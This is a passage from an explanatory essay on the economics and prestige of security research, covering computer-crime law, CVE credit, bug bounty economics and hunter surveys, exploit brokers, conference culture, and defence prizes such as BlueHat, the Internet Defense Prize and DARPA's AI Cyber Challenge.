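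That Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but it is vague about what counts as authorisation on a public website. In June 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and a colleague noticed that AT&T's website would return an iPad owner's email address to anyone who sent it the right serial number. They collected about 120,000 addresses, and Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker. A jury convicted him, and he served about 13 months of a 41-month sentence before an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state. The court didn't settle whether he had broken the law. Auernheimer collected far more addresses than he needed to prove the flaw, but a researcher who collected only a handful would have faced the same legal uncertainty.

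In May 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Act for good-faith security research. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* describes this as a hard-fought victory after years of advocacy. To qualify, researchers must design their work to avoid harm and use what they learn mainly to make that type of product or its users safer. Someone who finds a flaw in order to extort the owner gets no protection.

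Because Congress has not changed the Act, a later administration could withdraw the policy. For now, federal prosecutors decide who acted in good faith. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or other countries, and it doesn't stop companies from suing under the Act. It would have done little for Lynn or the Boston students, whose opponents were suing them.

It doesn't cover other laws either. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he spoke at DEF CON about the weak protection on electronic books. Prosecutors charged him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act over a program his employer sold for removing that protection. They eventually dropped the charges against him, and a jury acquitted the company. Good-faith security research now has an exemption from that law's ban on breaking digital locks. But the exemption lapses unless officials renew it every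 three years, and it doesn't cover distributing tools.

A company can fill part of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action over good-faith security research. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, offers standard wording for one. But the promise binds only the company that makes it, and a test may involve systems that belong to somebody else.

Nobody can count the research that fear has prevented, but there is limited evidence of how often people find flaws and don't report them. In Bugcrowd's *Inside the Mind of a Hacker* (2026), 65% of hackers said they had at some point not disclosed a flaw because there was no clear way to report it. Bugcrowd sells such reporting channels to companies, and a missing channel is not the same as a legal threat. Still, the figure is high for people who know about disclosure and mostly approve of it.

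### A catalogue of flaws became a record of credit

In the 1990s each security tool and database had its own names for flaws. An administrator with two scanners might not be able to tell whether they had found two flaws or one. In January 1999 David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, proposed a common list to match up the databases, not to honour anybody. MITRE launched the list as CVE that September with 321 entries.

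MITRE no longer assigns most identifiers itself. Hundreds of organisations can issue them, and most are vendors covering their own products. Others are independent, which helps researchers get credit when a vendor won't cooperate. As *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains, a researcher whose report the vendor ignores can get an identifier from an independent issuer and publish without the vendor's cooperation. The finder of a flaw that Microsoft denies can now get an entry in the same catalogue that Microsoft uses, instead of needing a mailing list and a newspaper as in the 1990s.

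The catalogue also has wide coverage outside the United States. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* counted 2,099 flaws published between October 2025 and September 2026 in Chinese firms' products, and 94% had a CVE identifier. The other 122 appeared only in China's national database.

Each record must identify the affected product and versions, describe the flaw and link to a public source. The issuer can add a severity score and a list of credits. The list can name the finder, the reporter, the people who worked on the fix, the analyst who checked the flaw, the coordinator who managed the response, a sponsor and a software tool.

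The record format allows credit for the engineer who wrote the fix, and the vendor, which often issues the record itself, could easily add the name. But credits are optional. An outsider who finds a flaw has a reason to ask for credit, while an employee who fixes it as part of the job may never think to ask. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often issuers credit each role.

### A CVE is closer to a paper than to a citation

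The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists give away their discoveries and own only the recognition for having made them first. Hackers who disclose flaws make a similar trade. Publishing a secret flaw destroys most of its monetary value to attackers, but the finder keeps the credit for finding it first. The identifier makes that credit public and permanent, and anyone can count how many identifiers a person has.

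A CVE is more like a published paper than the citation people sometimes compare it to, because it shows only that someone found a flaw and an issuer accepted it. A citation shows that another scientist found the work useful, but nothing in a CVE record grows as other people learn from the discovery. The severity score is a poor substitute for citations because it measures how much damage an attacker could do, and a very damaging flaw can be easy to find.

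A CVE for a flaw that the vendor has confirmed and fixed is in one respect stronger evidence than most papers, because the vendor had strong reasons to deny the flaw. Without that confirmation, a CVE may rest on little more than the finder's word.

### How a trivial bug scored 9.8 out of 10

Any count that brings rewards gives people a reason to inflate it. A minor flaw in a program with a dozen users adds as much to a researcher's total as React2Shell adds to Davidson's. A researcher who wants a high total therefore does better to search obscure, badly written software, where flaws are plentiful, than the well-defended programs that matter most. Researchers can also look through old bug fixes for anything that might pass as a security problem.

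Something like the second method produced CVE-2020-19909. It concerned curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. A user can tell curl how many seconds to wait before retrying a failed transfer. If the number was absurdly large, the calculation overflowed and curl retried too soon. Someone reported this in 2019, and curl's developers fixed it as an ordinary bug because only the person running the program could trigger it.

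In August 2023 a new CVE record described the bug as a vulnerability. The US standards agency NIST, which adds scores and other details to CVE records in its National Vulnerability Database, rated it 9.8 out of 10, nearly the score of React2Shell, which let strangers take over servers. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, learned of the record from a user, protested publicly and asked MITRE to reject it. MITRE refused, arguing that the overflow was a genuine weakness and could make curl retry far more often than intended. It marked the record, which still exists, as disputed, and NIST cut the score to 3.3. In January 2024 curl became an issuer of CVE identifiers, which gave its developers first say over new ones for their own program.

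Stenberg could not find out who had filed the record. The filer took no public credit, so this may not have been an attempt to pad a CV, but it shows how easy that would have been. Better staffing wouldn't remove the underlying conflict. If outsiders can get an identifier without the vendor's consent, some will file nonsense that volunteers must spend time rebutting, but if vendors control the identifiers for their own products, some will deny real flaws, as Microsoft did in 1997. The best compromise is probably to allow appeals to an independent body, though somebody has to pay people to hear them.

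### More flaws than the catalogue can describe

The US government provides most of CVE's funding, which nearly stopped in April 2025. MITRE warned that its contract was about to expire, and CISA extended it at the last minute. A plan reported in June 2026 would write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August officials were warning Congress that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

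Meanwhile, the number of published flaws has risen sharply. Issuers had published more than 67,000 records in 2026 by mid-September, and *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) gives a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, driven partly by AI-assisted research. That is about 260 a day, so CVE now adds as many records every day and a quarter as its original list contained.

The people who make the records in NIST's database usable have been falling badly behind since early 2024. Starks (2026) reports in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that annual submissions to the database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database, according to Edwards (2026) in *NIST Seeks Input on National Vulnerability Database Modernization*.

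CISA published its own plan in September 2026, announcing a "Quality Era" for CVE. The experts Starks interviewed liked the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers at OWASP, said that a large and growing share of new records don't identify the affected software in machine-readable form. Without that, companies have to check by hand whether they run the software. Caitlin Condon of the security firm VulnCheck pointed out that CISA could already measure many of the plan's indicators of success but doesn't publish them.

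The rewards help explain this. A researcher who files a record can list it on a CV, while an analyst who spends an afternoon working out exactly which versions are affected usually isn't credited by name.

### Does the credit help anyone's career?

Public credit for reporting flaws probably helps people get jobs, but no published study seems to have measured this. In Bugcrowd's survey, 48% of respondents said that hacking had helped them get a job. The respondents were still hacking, though, and many had presumably done well out of it. The figure also covers everything they had learned and earned as hackers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of public credit.

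Duplicate discoveries would allow a better test. When two people report the same flaw a few days apart, the first often gets the credit and the second gets little or nothing, although both have shown the same skill. A researcher could follow such pairs and compare their later jobs, pay and invitations to speak. Vendors and bounty platforms already have records of these pairs because they have to decide which report came first.

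## What did bug bounties change, and for whom?

Bug bounties added money to the credit that people could already earn by reporting flaws, and they let outsiders do the work without first getting a job. They clearly helped companies find flaws, but it is much less clear whether they raised the standing of the people who find them.

### From a free car to the Pentagon

In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready promised a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its new operating system. People who built the later programmes tell the story in Duo Security's oral history *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money*. The offer was an advertisement for the system's reliability, and few companies copied it. In 1995 Netscape made the first offer aimed at security, with cash and merchandise for people who reported security bugs in a test version of its web browser. This gave the company extra testers before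 the final release.

Neither offer helped someone who had found a flaw in a product whose maker paid nothing. In 2002 the security company iDefense addressed this by buying flaws itself. It reported them to the vendors and gave its own customers early warning, so its customers in effect paid for the bounties. Its staff looked for suppliers among people who had published flaws on Bugtraq. One of these people, Pedram Amini, asked who at iDefense was checking the reports. Nobody was, and checking them became his first job after university.

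Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began paying $500 for critical flaws in 2004. Mozilla relied heavily on volunteers, and the bounty led to an argument over why it should pay for a bug report but not for a new feature or a fix. Lucas Adamski, who directed security engineering there, answered that flaws already had buyers on the underground market, while nobody would pay for an unrequested feature. Mozilla therefore paid finders and not fixers because finders could sell elsewhere, so the payments don't show that finding flaws was worth more to users than fixing them.

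The Zero Day Initiative, which the network company 3Com started in 2005, also bought reports of flaws in other companies' products. It used them to update its customers' intrusion-blocking equipment while the vendor worked on a fix. It also set vendors a deadline. In *15 Years of the Zero Day Initiative*, Gorenc (2020) credits the deadline with helping to cut vendors' response time from more than 180 days to less than 120.

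Many vendors still paid nothing for bug reports. In 2009 the researchers Charlie Miller, Dino Dai Zovi and Alex Sotirov called a sort of strike under the slogan "No More Free Bugs". Miller says that many people did stop reporting. After about nine months he realised that this helped the vendors, because fewer reports meant fewer patches, and fewer patches made the software look more secure to customers, who could not see how the strike was harming them.

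Google broke the deadlock in 2010 by paying for flaws in Chrome and then in its websites. Including the websites was bolder, because testing someone else's live service is legally riskier than testing a browser on your own computer. Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* describes the competition over rewards that followed. Google's first top reward was $1,337, which spells "leet", or elite, in hacker slang. Mozilla raised its reward to $3,000, and Google's maximum eventually reached $31,337.

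Facebook's experience shows why others followed. It had commissioned a professional break-in test every week for a year, and the tests found about 80 flaws in total. Alex Rice, who worked on Facebook's security, told Duo Security that the company felt confident when it then launched a bounty on a Friday in 2011, and that it had confirmed about 300 flaws by Monday morning.

Microsoft took longer to start paying for bug reports. One of its executives had said publicly in 2008 that it would never do so while he worked there, and people were already sending it at least 250,000 emails a year about bugs without being paid. Katie Moussouris, who eventually got a bounty started, limited it to narrow areas because paying for one common kind of Windows flaw "would bankrupt us".

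Smaller companies liked the idea of bug bounties but told the future founder of Bugcrowd that they didn't trust hackers, couldn't manage a conversation with the entire internet and had no idea how to pay someone in Uzbekistan. Bugcrowd and HackerOne built platforms that handle these problems for them.

The US government ran its first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. It gave more than 1,400 hackers permission to attack its systems without risking prison, and one of them found a flaw within 13 minutes. The Pentagon paid $75,000 for 138 reports, an average of about $540 each. Moussouris, who advised on the programme, had recommended against starting with cash rewards. She thought an organisation should first be able to investigate a flaw, fix it and test the fix.

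### What a search is worth

A hunter starts with the programme's *scope*, which sets out the systems outsiders may test and the kinds of flaw the company will accept. A table lists the reward for each kind. The hunter then searches for a flaw, proves that it is real and writes a report.

*Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles a submitted report. Security engineers triage it, judging how well written it is, how severe the flaw is and what damage it could do. They merge duplicates and pass genuine problems to the teams responsible for the products. Most reports never lead to a bug that a product team must handle. Finally, reviewers decide the reward. The published table gives only maximums, and reviewers can add a bonus for a good report or pay less for a flaw that is hard to exploit.

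Programmes normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, so a hunter can find a real one and still earn nothing. Suppose a hunter has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, somebody else has already reported 40% of such finds, and the reward is $5,000. The expected return is

0.10 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $300

for the whole search. If the search takes 20 hours, that is $15 an hour.

Hunters also face a lot of risk that the average doesn't show. With these invented but not outlandish numbers, 94% of searches earn nothing, and a hunter who makes ten of them has about a 54% chance of earning nothing. The company, meanwhile, pays $5,000 for roughly 17 searches, or more than 330 hours of work, and never hears about most of them. That is a good deal for the company as long as enough people want to search.

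Skill raises the expected payout. An expert who has a 30% chance of finding a bug, and who looks where only 20% of finds are duplicates, can expect $1,200 from the same reward. A hunter who is four times as productive can make a living from this work even though the first hunter can't.

### Higher rewards moved the experts

In July 2024 Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues used Google's records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months from July. The programme received reports of three more flaws a month in its most sensitive systems. Reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 a month to 4.7, while the average payment for one rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two other Google programmes that hadn't changed their rewards had no significant increase.

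Economists measure this response as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in supply divided by the percentage change in price. For the exceptional reports it was 211% ÷ 157%, or about 1.3. For all flaws of high or critical severity it was only about 0.24, because payments rose by 230% and the number of flaws by 55%. These estimates are rough because the monthly numbers are small, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5.4.

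Google attracted a few very productive newcomers, and its existing hunters spent more of their effort on the valuable targets, but the number of new hunters joining each month did not rise. Wang and colleagues suggest that hunters are either professionals, who respond to the price, or people who happen to find a flaw while using a product and report it for whatever the company pays. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost part of what Google gained.

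So a higher reward can direct skilled people to important problems, but there is little sign that it produces more skilled people, at least within six months. Moussouris reached a similar conclusion when she modelled the market. She estimated that perhaps a few thousand people in the world can find the hardest flaws at any time, and thought that more money doesn't make others learn faster.

Atefi and colleagues (2023) studied Chromium and Firefox and found that outside bounty hunters report different types of flaw from those that internal teams discover, which is a strong argument for having both. But the flaws hunters reported also differed from those attackers were exploiting, so a company that pays by severity alone may buy many flaws that no attacker was going to use.

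### What hunters say they want

*Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) reports a three-stage study of what influences bug hunters. First, 56 hunters listed, in their own words, everything that influenced them. The researchers reduced the answers to 54 factors in four groups: choosing a programme, the challenges of hunting, its benefits, and useful platform features. Next, 159 hunters rated every factor on a seven-point scale. The researchers probably recruited most of these hunters by messaging people with recently published reports. Finally, they interviewed 24 hunters, for 43 minutes on average, to learn the reasons behind the ratings.

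Akgul and colleagues looked only at which of two factors each hunter rated higher, because averaging the ratings would assume that the step from "moderately" to "very" important is the same size as the step from "very" to "extremely". They then used a Bradley-Terry model, which converts many such comparisons into one score per factor, much as sports teams can be ranked from their match results. In the model, the probability that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 and altruism 0.062, so the estimated probability that a hunter puts money above altruism is 0.191 ÷ (0.191 + 0.062), or about 75%.

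The scores for the ten benefits add up to 1, so a benefit of average importance would score 0.1.

| Benefit of bug hunting | Score | Chance that a hunter puts money above it | Listed unprompted, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.191 | – | 42 |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% | 32 |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% | 20 |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 62% | 4 |
| Flexible work | 0.095 | 67% | 16 |
| Career | 0.091 | 68% | 11 |
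| Community | 0.071 | 73% | 3 |
| Altruism | 0.062 | 75% | 5 |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% | 14 |
| Gifts and other non-cash rewards | 0.013 | 94% | 4 |

Hunters value money most, with learning close behind. They learn mostly from one another's published reports, as 18 of the 24 interviewees mentioned. Hardly any hunters listed safe harbour unprompted, but it ranked fourth when they were shown it as an option. They may take it for granted until it is missing, since six interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without it.

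Reputation scored about half the average and came second to last, although some earlier researchers had guessed that it might matter as much as money. Fourteen people listed it unprompted, but when hunters compared it with another benefit, they usually chose the other one.

That doesn't prove hunters are indifferent to what their peers think. The survey described reputation as things like platform points and a following, and it counted career and community separately. People may also be shy about admitting they want admiration. Everyone who answered was already hunting, so anyone who cared mainly about prestige may have gone into something else.

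Reputation also helps hunters get the things they ranked above it. Five interviewees said it brought them invitations to private programmes, and nine said companies don't take reports seriously from hunters who lack it. Reputation may matter more now that GitHub has split its bounty into a public scheme and a private one, as Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. If other companies do the same, beginners may find it harder to reach the better-paid work.

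### Flexible hours or insecure piecework?

The harshest criticism of bounties comes from Ellis and Stevens, in *Bounty Everything* (2022), which draws on interviews with hackers. They call the work piecework, because companies pay by the bug on terms that vary greatly from one to the next. Companies seem happy to use a diverse workforce, they argue, but only while denying it the job security and access that core security staff enjoy. They worry that a badly designed bounty can prop up the habit of rushing out unfinished software and letting insecure workers find the faults. Stevens's announcement, *Report Launch*, describes an industry that "relies on vulnerable workers to fix vulnerable systems". (Strictly speaking, the hunters find the flaws and somebody else has to fix them.)

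The survey by Akgul and colleagues supports much of this. Hunters complained most about companies that answer slowly or not at all, and companies that pay less than expected. Sixteen of the 24 interviewees had disagreed with a company's verdict on a report, and five suspected that some companies trick hunters to avoid paying. A platform can mediate, but it generally can't overrule the company, which is its customer. Two hunters said they might keep a flaw to themselves rather than argue about whether it was in scope.

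A programme can even cut a reward after the hunter has done the work. The Internet Bug Bounty is a shared fund that pays for flaws found in widely used open-source software. *HackerOne takes an axe to its bug bounty rewards* (Lyons, 2026) describes a hunter who waited months for the fund to pay and then got far less than the old rate, because it had cut its rewards for critical flaws by more than 75%.

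But many hunters don't depend on this income. Fourteen interviewees mentioned flexible hours, and four kept a full-time job for financial stability. In the survey for HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), 31% of researchers said they hacked for one to nine hours a week and 29% for 30 hours or more. For the first group, hacking is something like a paid hobby. Ellis and Stevens's criticism applies much more strongly to the second group, who have no employer to share the risk of failed searches.

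Earnings are very uneven. HackerOne's programmes paid out $81 million between July 2024 and June 2025, and the top 100 earners took $31.8 million, or 39%. The top earner made $1,079,738 in the year, while the average was $39,500 and the median $13,800. The report calls the top 100 "all-time" earners, but $31.8 million can't be their lifetime income, because an earlier count in HKCERT's *HackerOne paid ethical hackers over 300 million in bug bounties* found that thirty hackers had already passed $1 million each, and one of them $4 million.

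HackerOne doesn't say which hackers the average and the median include. If they include everyone who shared the $81 million, that group is only about 2,050 people. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) reported more than a million registered hackers. Most of them probably looked around and left, but a beginner who signs up because of headlines about million-dollar earnings is very unlikely to earn anything close to that.

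The survey by Akgul and colleagues, which reached more ordinary hunters, gives a similar impression. Of the 115 people in the rating study who disclosed their bounty income, 90 made less than $30,000 a year. The median information security analyst in the United States earns more than four times that, so it is poor pay for a skilled worker there, but it can be a good income in India, the country with the largest share of HackerOne's community. Matt Tait, a British security researcher, told Popular Science that he had never heard of anyone in cybersecurity leaving a job to hunt bounties for the money.

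### Brokers pay more, but for something else

Someone who finds a serious flaw can also sell it to a criminal, or to a broker who resells exploits to governments. These buyers want the flaw to stay unfixed. Adamski recalled competing with an underground market that could pay $10,000, $100,000 or more for an exploit, at least 20 times Mozilla's original bounty. The gap later narrowed for the most valuable exploits. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without its owner doing anything, while Apple's highest bounty was $1 million.

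Vendors and brokers pay for different things. A vendor needs enough evidence to understand the flaw and repair it. A broker wants a reliable exploit that nobody else has, and Adamski pointed out that turning a flaw into a weapon takes a lot of work. Some of the extra money pays for that labour, and some makes up for the danger, since Dai Zovi noted that the buyer might be an organised crime group whose members kill people.

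Bounties also make the exploits that brokers sell less valuable. Amini remembers three researchers in different parts of the world submitting the same flaw at around the same time. When several people find the same flaw, one honest report can ruin an exploit that someone else bought for a large sum. According to an economic model in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, a bounty also persuades some would-be attackers to report flaws to the company instead.

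A bounty can therefore be lower than the highest bid, as long as it makes reporting worth the trouble for people who would never sell to criminals but might otherwise do nothing. Miller was one of them. He once kept an exploit for Apple's Safari browser for a year because he saw no personal benefit in reporting it, then used it to win the hacking contest Pwn2Own.

### Paid work more than prestige

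Bounties made some people admired outside their field. In 2015 The Christian Science Monitor compared the talent for finding security holes to the basketball star Stephen Curry's jump shot. Chris Evans, who led security for Chrome, thought hackers wanted people to take their work seriously. So besides paying those who found bugs, Google credited them in the browser's release notes, let them publish their work and put them in touch with its engineers.

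At Yahoo, Ramses Martinez had no formal way to reward people who reported flaws, so he sent them T-shirts he bought with his own money. He found they also wanted a letter they could show to a boss or a client. In HackerOne's 2021 survey, 62% of hackers said they hacked to advance their careers.

However, most of this recognition doesn't require a bounty. A letter or a line in the release notes costs almost nothing, and hackers were already building reputations on Bugtraq in the 1990s. The money probably helped make hackers respectable as a group, since a company that advertises a reward can hardly treat everyone who claims it like a criminal. But nobody has measured how peers regarded hunters before and after bounties became common. Judging by what hunters say they value and by who earns the money, bounties mainly paid for labour, and raised the standing of a fairly small number of people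 who were exceptionally good at it.

Bounties did even less for the people who receive the reports. Google's Chrome programme was unusual in paying a bonus to hunters who also supplied a fix. According to HackerOne (2026), bounty payments rose again, to $89.1 million in the year to June 2026. The average time to fix a critical flaw fell by 61% in two years, but the number of valid reports waiting for a fix grew by 131%. In October 2026 Google paused cash rewards for flaws in open-source software because its reviewers couldn't keep up with automated reports (TechSpot, *Google pauses bug bounties for open source*, 2026).

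## Have security conferences and prizes honoured defence or attack?

Conferences and prizes are better evidence of prestige than bounties, because they honour people in front of their peers, while companies mostly pay bounties out of public view. The best-known conferences and prizes in security have mainly honoured attack. Since 2011 several organisations have offered prizes for defence, but much of that money has gone to people who found a new flaw.

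### An exploit makes a better show

Black Hat, which is aimed at professionals, and DEF CON, a looser gathering of hackers, take place in Las Vegas every summer. At Black Hat in 2010, the researcher Barnaby Jack made two cash machines on stage spit out banknotes within moments. The audience needed no expertise to see that the attack worked. Securing the machines would have made a less striking demonstration, because the only visible result would have been that they kept their money.

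McGraw, whose complaint about Black Hat started the mailing-list quarrel of 2011, called this the "NASCAR effect". He wrote that people watch motor racing for the crashes, and that there are no television channels about Volvo's safety. His books on attacking software outsold his books on building it securely by three to one. That is the only figure in his complaint, and it measures what readers buy, which may differ from what they respect.

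McGraw also thought the fame was easy to win. He cited Charlie Miller, who found flaws in Apple's products by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program huge numbers of slightly altered files and seeing which ones crash it. Some of Miller's tools were reportedly five lines long, and Miller said the method mostly took patience. McGraw asked why Apple couldn't run such tests itself, and he wanted Black Hat to add a track on security engineering.

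The usual reply is that attack talks show defenders what to defend against. A paper from the year of McGraw's complaint, on the ways an attacker could get into a modern car's computers, supports this. In 2025 the academic conference USENIX Security gave it an award for lasting influence. Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director awarded Test of Time honor for auto security research* (2025) credits the research with helping to bring about new security standards for vehicles. The lab's co-director co-wrote the paper, so the lab is not a neutral source, but such standards would be hard to write without knowing how the attacks work.

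Even if the reply is right, it doesn't explain why the people who use the findings so rarely get to speak. *Hacking is Sexy, But Defending is the Grown-up Thing To Do*, an opinion column in SecurityWeek, described the conferences celebrating hacking as too many to count and asked where the ones for defenders were. It proposed inviting defenders who had applied published research in their own organisations to speak.

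### Stamos told the hackers they were studying the wrong attacks

The reply also holds only if the attacks shown on stage resemble the ones people suffer. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, disputed that they do when he opened Black Hat's twentieth-anniversary conference in 2017. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2017) reports three criticisms.

First, researchers cared more about how complex a flaw was than about how much harm it did. They admired attacks that used flaws unknown even to the software's maker, but real attackers use the simplest method that works, and most people never encounter such sophisticated attacks. According to Threatpost, Stamos said that reused passwords, phishing and spam did far more damage, and that the community dismissed them as uninteresting.

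Second, Stamos argued that the security community punished people for deploying imperfect solutions. His example was WhatsApp, which had brought end-to-end encryption to a billion users and then drew criticism for its compromises. He was partly defending his employer, Facebook, which owned WhatsApp, but such criticism does discourage people who build safeguards.

Third, security people dealt badly with everyone else. They blamed users for not being perfect and looked down on the people whose systems they broke. Stamos told them they were no smarter than those people, and asked for more empathy towards the police, even from those who opposed the police over encryption.

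Stamos still wanted researchers to attack things. He called good defence "the child of offensive research" and said only that the balance between the two was a little off. In eWeek's *Facebook Donates $1M in New Funds for Internet Security at Black Hat* (2017), he asks for as much thought about eliminating whole classes of flaws as about "spectacular demos on stage". This was an experienced insider's impression, and neither he nor McGraw counted talks.

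### Microsoft's $200,000 defence prize

McGraw had hoped that a new contest, the BlueHat Prize, might help. Microsoft announced it at Black Hat in 2011, and its *BlueHat Prize* (2012) describes the contest as a request that researchers turn their talent to defence. Entrants had to submit a prototype that would stop attackers from exploiting a common family of memory errors, including errors nobody had found yet.

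All three finalists worked on stopping *return-oriented programming*. Windows could already refuse to run code that an attacker smuggled in as data, so attackers instead strung together short, harmless pieces of the program's own code into a harmful sequence. Intel's processors keep a record of recent jumps from one piece of code to another. The winning entry, kBouncer, checked this record for jumps that a normal program wouldn't make. Because the hardware already kept the record, the check didn't slow programs down much.

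Microsoft received 20 submissions for its BlueHat Prize (Microsoft, 2012). Moussouris (2012) announced that Vasilis Pappas, a Columbia University student, had won $200,000 for kBouncer and Ivan Fratric had won $50,000 for ROPGuard, with a surprise $10,000 for Jared DeMott. The winners kept the rights to their work and licensed it to Microsoft, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft announces finalists of BlueHat Prize* (2012).

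The runner-up's entry, ROPGuard, reached users first. Microsoft had built it into EMET, its free tool for hardening Windows programs, and released it in the same week as the awards, according to Softpedia's *Microsoft Announces BlueHat Prize Contest Winners*. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published ways around kBouncer, the winning entry, in 2014. It was still a reasonable choice, since it made attacks harder and gave later designers something to improve on.

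In 2013 Microsoft replaced the contest with standing offers of up to $100,000 for a new way past Windows' protections and up to $50,000 for an idea that would block it. At first, only people who had also submitted an attack could claim the defensive reward. Microsoft raised the maximum defensive reward to $100,000 in 2015, matching the maximum for an attack.

### Half of the defence prizes went to finding flaws

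Facebook and USENIX, the association that runs USENIX Security, created the Internet Defense Prize in 2014 for research that protects the internet. The $1 million in reports of Stamos's speech was a budget for defensive research, though the reports could give the impression that the prize had risen to that amount. *Facebook awards $200,000 to 2018 Internet Defense Prize winners* (Hooimeijer and Leontiadis, 2018) explains that $800,000 went to ten research grants and $200,000 to prizes. First place was worth $100,000, the same as the year before.

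Of ten first prizes awarded between 2014 and 2026, five went to finding flaws:

- Facebook's *Internet Defense Prize* (2014) names the first winners, Johannes Dahse and Thorsten Holz, who got $50,000 for a program that finds hidden flaws in websites. Dahse told USENIX's *Thoughts from the Winners of Inaugural Internet Defense Prize* (2014) that he had first thought of using it in hacking contests.
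- The 2018 winners tested how well browsers enforce their own rules on cookies.
- The 2021 winners described a way to make processors leak secrets. USENIX (2021) also gave second place to an attack on the training of AI models and third place to a method of flooding websites with traffic.
- The 2022 winners, listed by Handelman (2022), in *USENIX Security ’22*, showed that outsiders can recognise OpenVPN, a tool people use to hide what they do online.
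- The 2026 winners discovered that Android apps could secretly link people's web browsing to their identities.

Another three prizes went to work on monitoring. Facebook (2017) rewarded a method for detecting phishing emails aimed at a company's staff, and Facebook (2020) rewarded an 11-month study that used decoys to learn about robocalls. The 2025 winners found more than 16,000 hacked servers by checking for digital keys that known attackers leave behind (Max Planck Institute for Informatics, 2025).

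The other two prizes went to defensive work. The 2016 prize went to New Hope, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key that is meant to withstand quantum computers (Facebook, *2016 Internet Defense Prize Winner*, 2016). The 2019 prize went to a method for isolating sensitive data inside a program (Hooimeijer, *Facebook awards $100,000 to 2019 Internet Defense Prize winners*, 2019). New Hope probably had the greatest influence, since two of its designers later helped create Kyber, the basis of a US encryption standard.

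None of the ten prizes went to repair work. This count leaves out 2015, 2023 and 2024. SoS-VO's *UChicago Researchers Win Internet Defense Prize and Distinguished Paper Awards* (2023) lists a Chicago team among the 2023 winners. The team's tool, Glaze, helps artists stop AI from copying their style, so it counts as protection. Sorting the papers takes some judgement, because a paper that exposes a flaw often proposes a fix too. The judges were also choosing among research papers, which people who maintain software seldom write.

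The judges could reasonably say that finding flaws defends the internet. After the 2026 winners reported the tracking, the main Android browsers and Android itself added protections, according to IMDEA Networks (2026). Members of Congress also wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the tracking. His company founded the prize, but USENIX has chosen the winners independently since 2022. Three institutions shared the 2026 cash award of $25,000.

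### Pwn2Own pays more for one flaw

At the hacking contest Pwn2Own, contestants have to break into an up-to-date product on the spot. The May 2026 contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The average payment of about $27,600 per flaw was more than that year's Internet Defense Prize. The winning team, DEVCORE, took $505,000. One of its exploits earned $200,000 (SecurityWeek, *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026), as much cash as the BlueHat Prize.

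The gap in prize money makes the gap in respect look larger than it is. Pwn2Own's prizes, like bug bounties, have to compete with what brokers pay for exploits, and brokers don't buy published papers on spotting phishing. The contest also helps defenders, because vendors get the details and the usual 90 days to release a fix, though the engineers who write the fixes win no prize.

Pwn2Own is also far easier to judge than the BlueHat Prize, because everyone can see whether the contestant broke into the target. Microsoft took almost a year to announce the BlueHat Prize, collect prototypes and choose a winner, and two years later researchers were publishing ways to bypass the winning defence.

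### A contest that paid more for repairs

The AI Cyber Challenge shows that a contest can reward repair if its organisers are willing to do the extra judging. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in widely used free software without human help. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, had required systems to exploit flaws as well as find and fix them (*ATLANTIS*, 2025).

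Forty-two teams entered DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The best seven each won $2 million at the semifinal during DEF CON, where an exhibition about the contest drew more than 12,500 visits (DARPA, 2024). The final ran for about 143 hours, and the organisers had planted 63 flaws in the software.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. An input that proved a flaw was real earned one or two points, while a working repair earned three to six. Judging correctly whether an automated warning was genuine earned up to one point. A system could earn up to seven more by correctly linking the evidence, warning and repair that belonged to one flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. The organisers wanted the points to reflect how much of developers' time each result would save or waste, so they rewarded triage as well as repair. They also gave fewer points for late answers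 and cut the scores of systems that submitted many wrong ones.

In the semifinal, a system could score for a repair only if it had also proved that the flaw existed. In the final, the organisers tested each repair against every team's evidence, so a system that was good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them could still score.

| Team | Points for finding | Points for repairing | Final score | Place if only finding had counted |
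|---|---|---|---|---|
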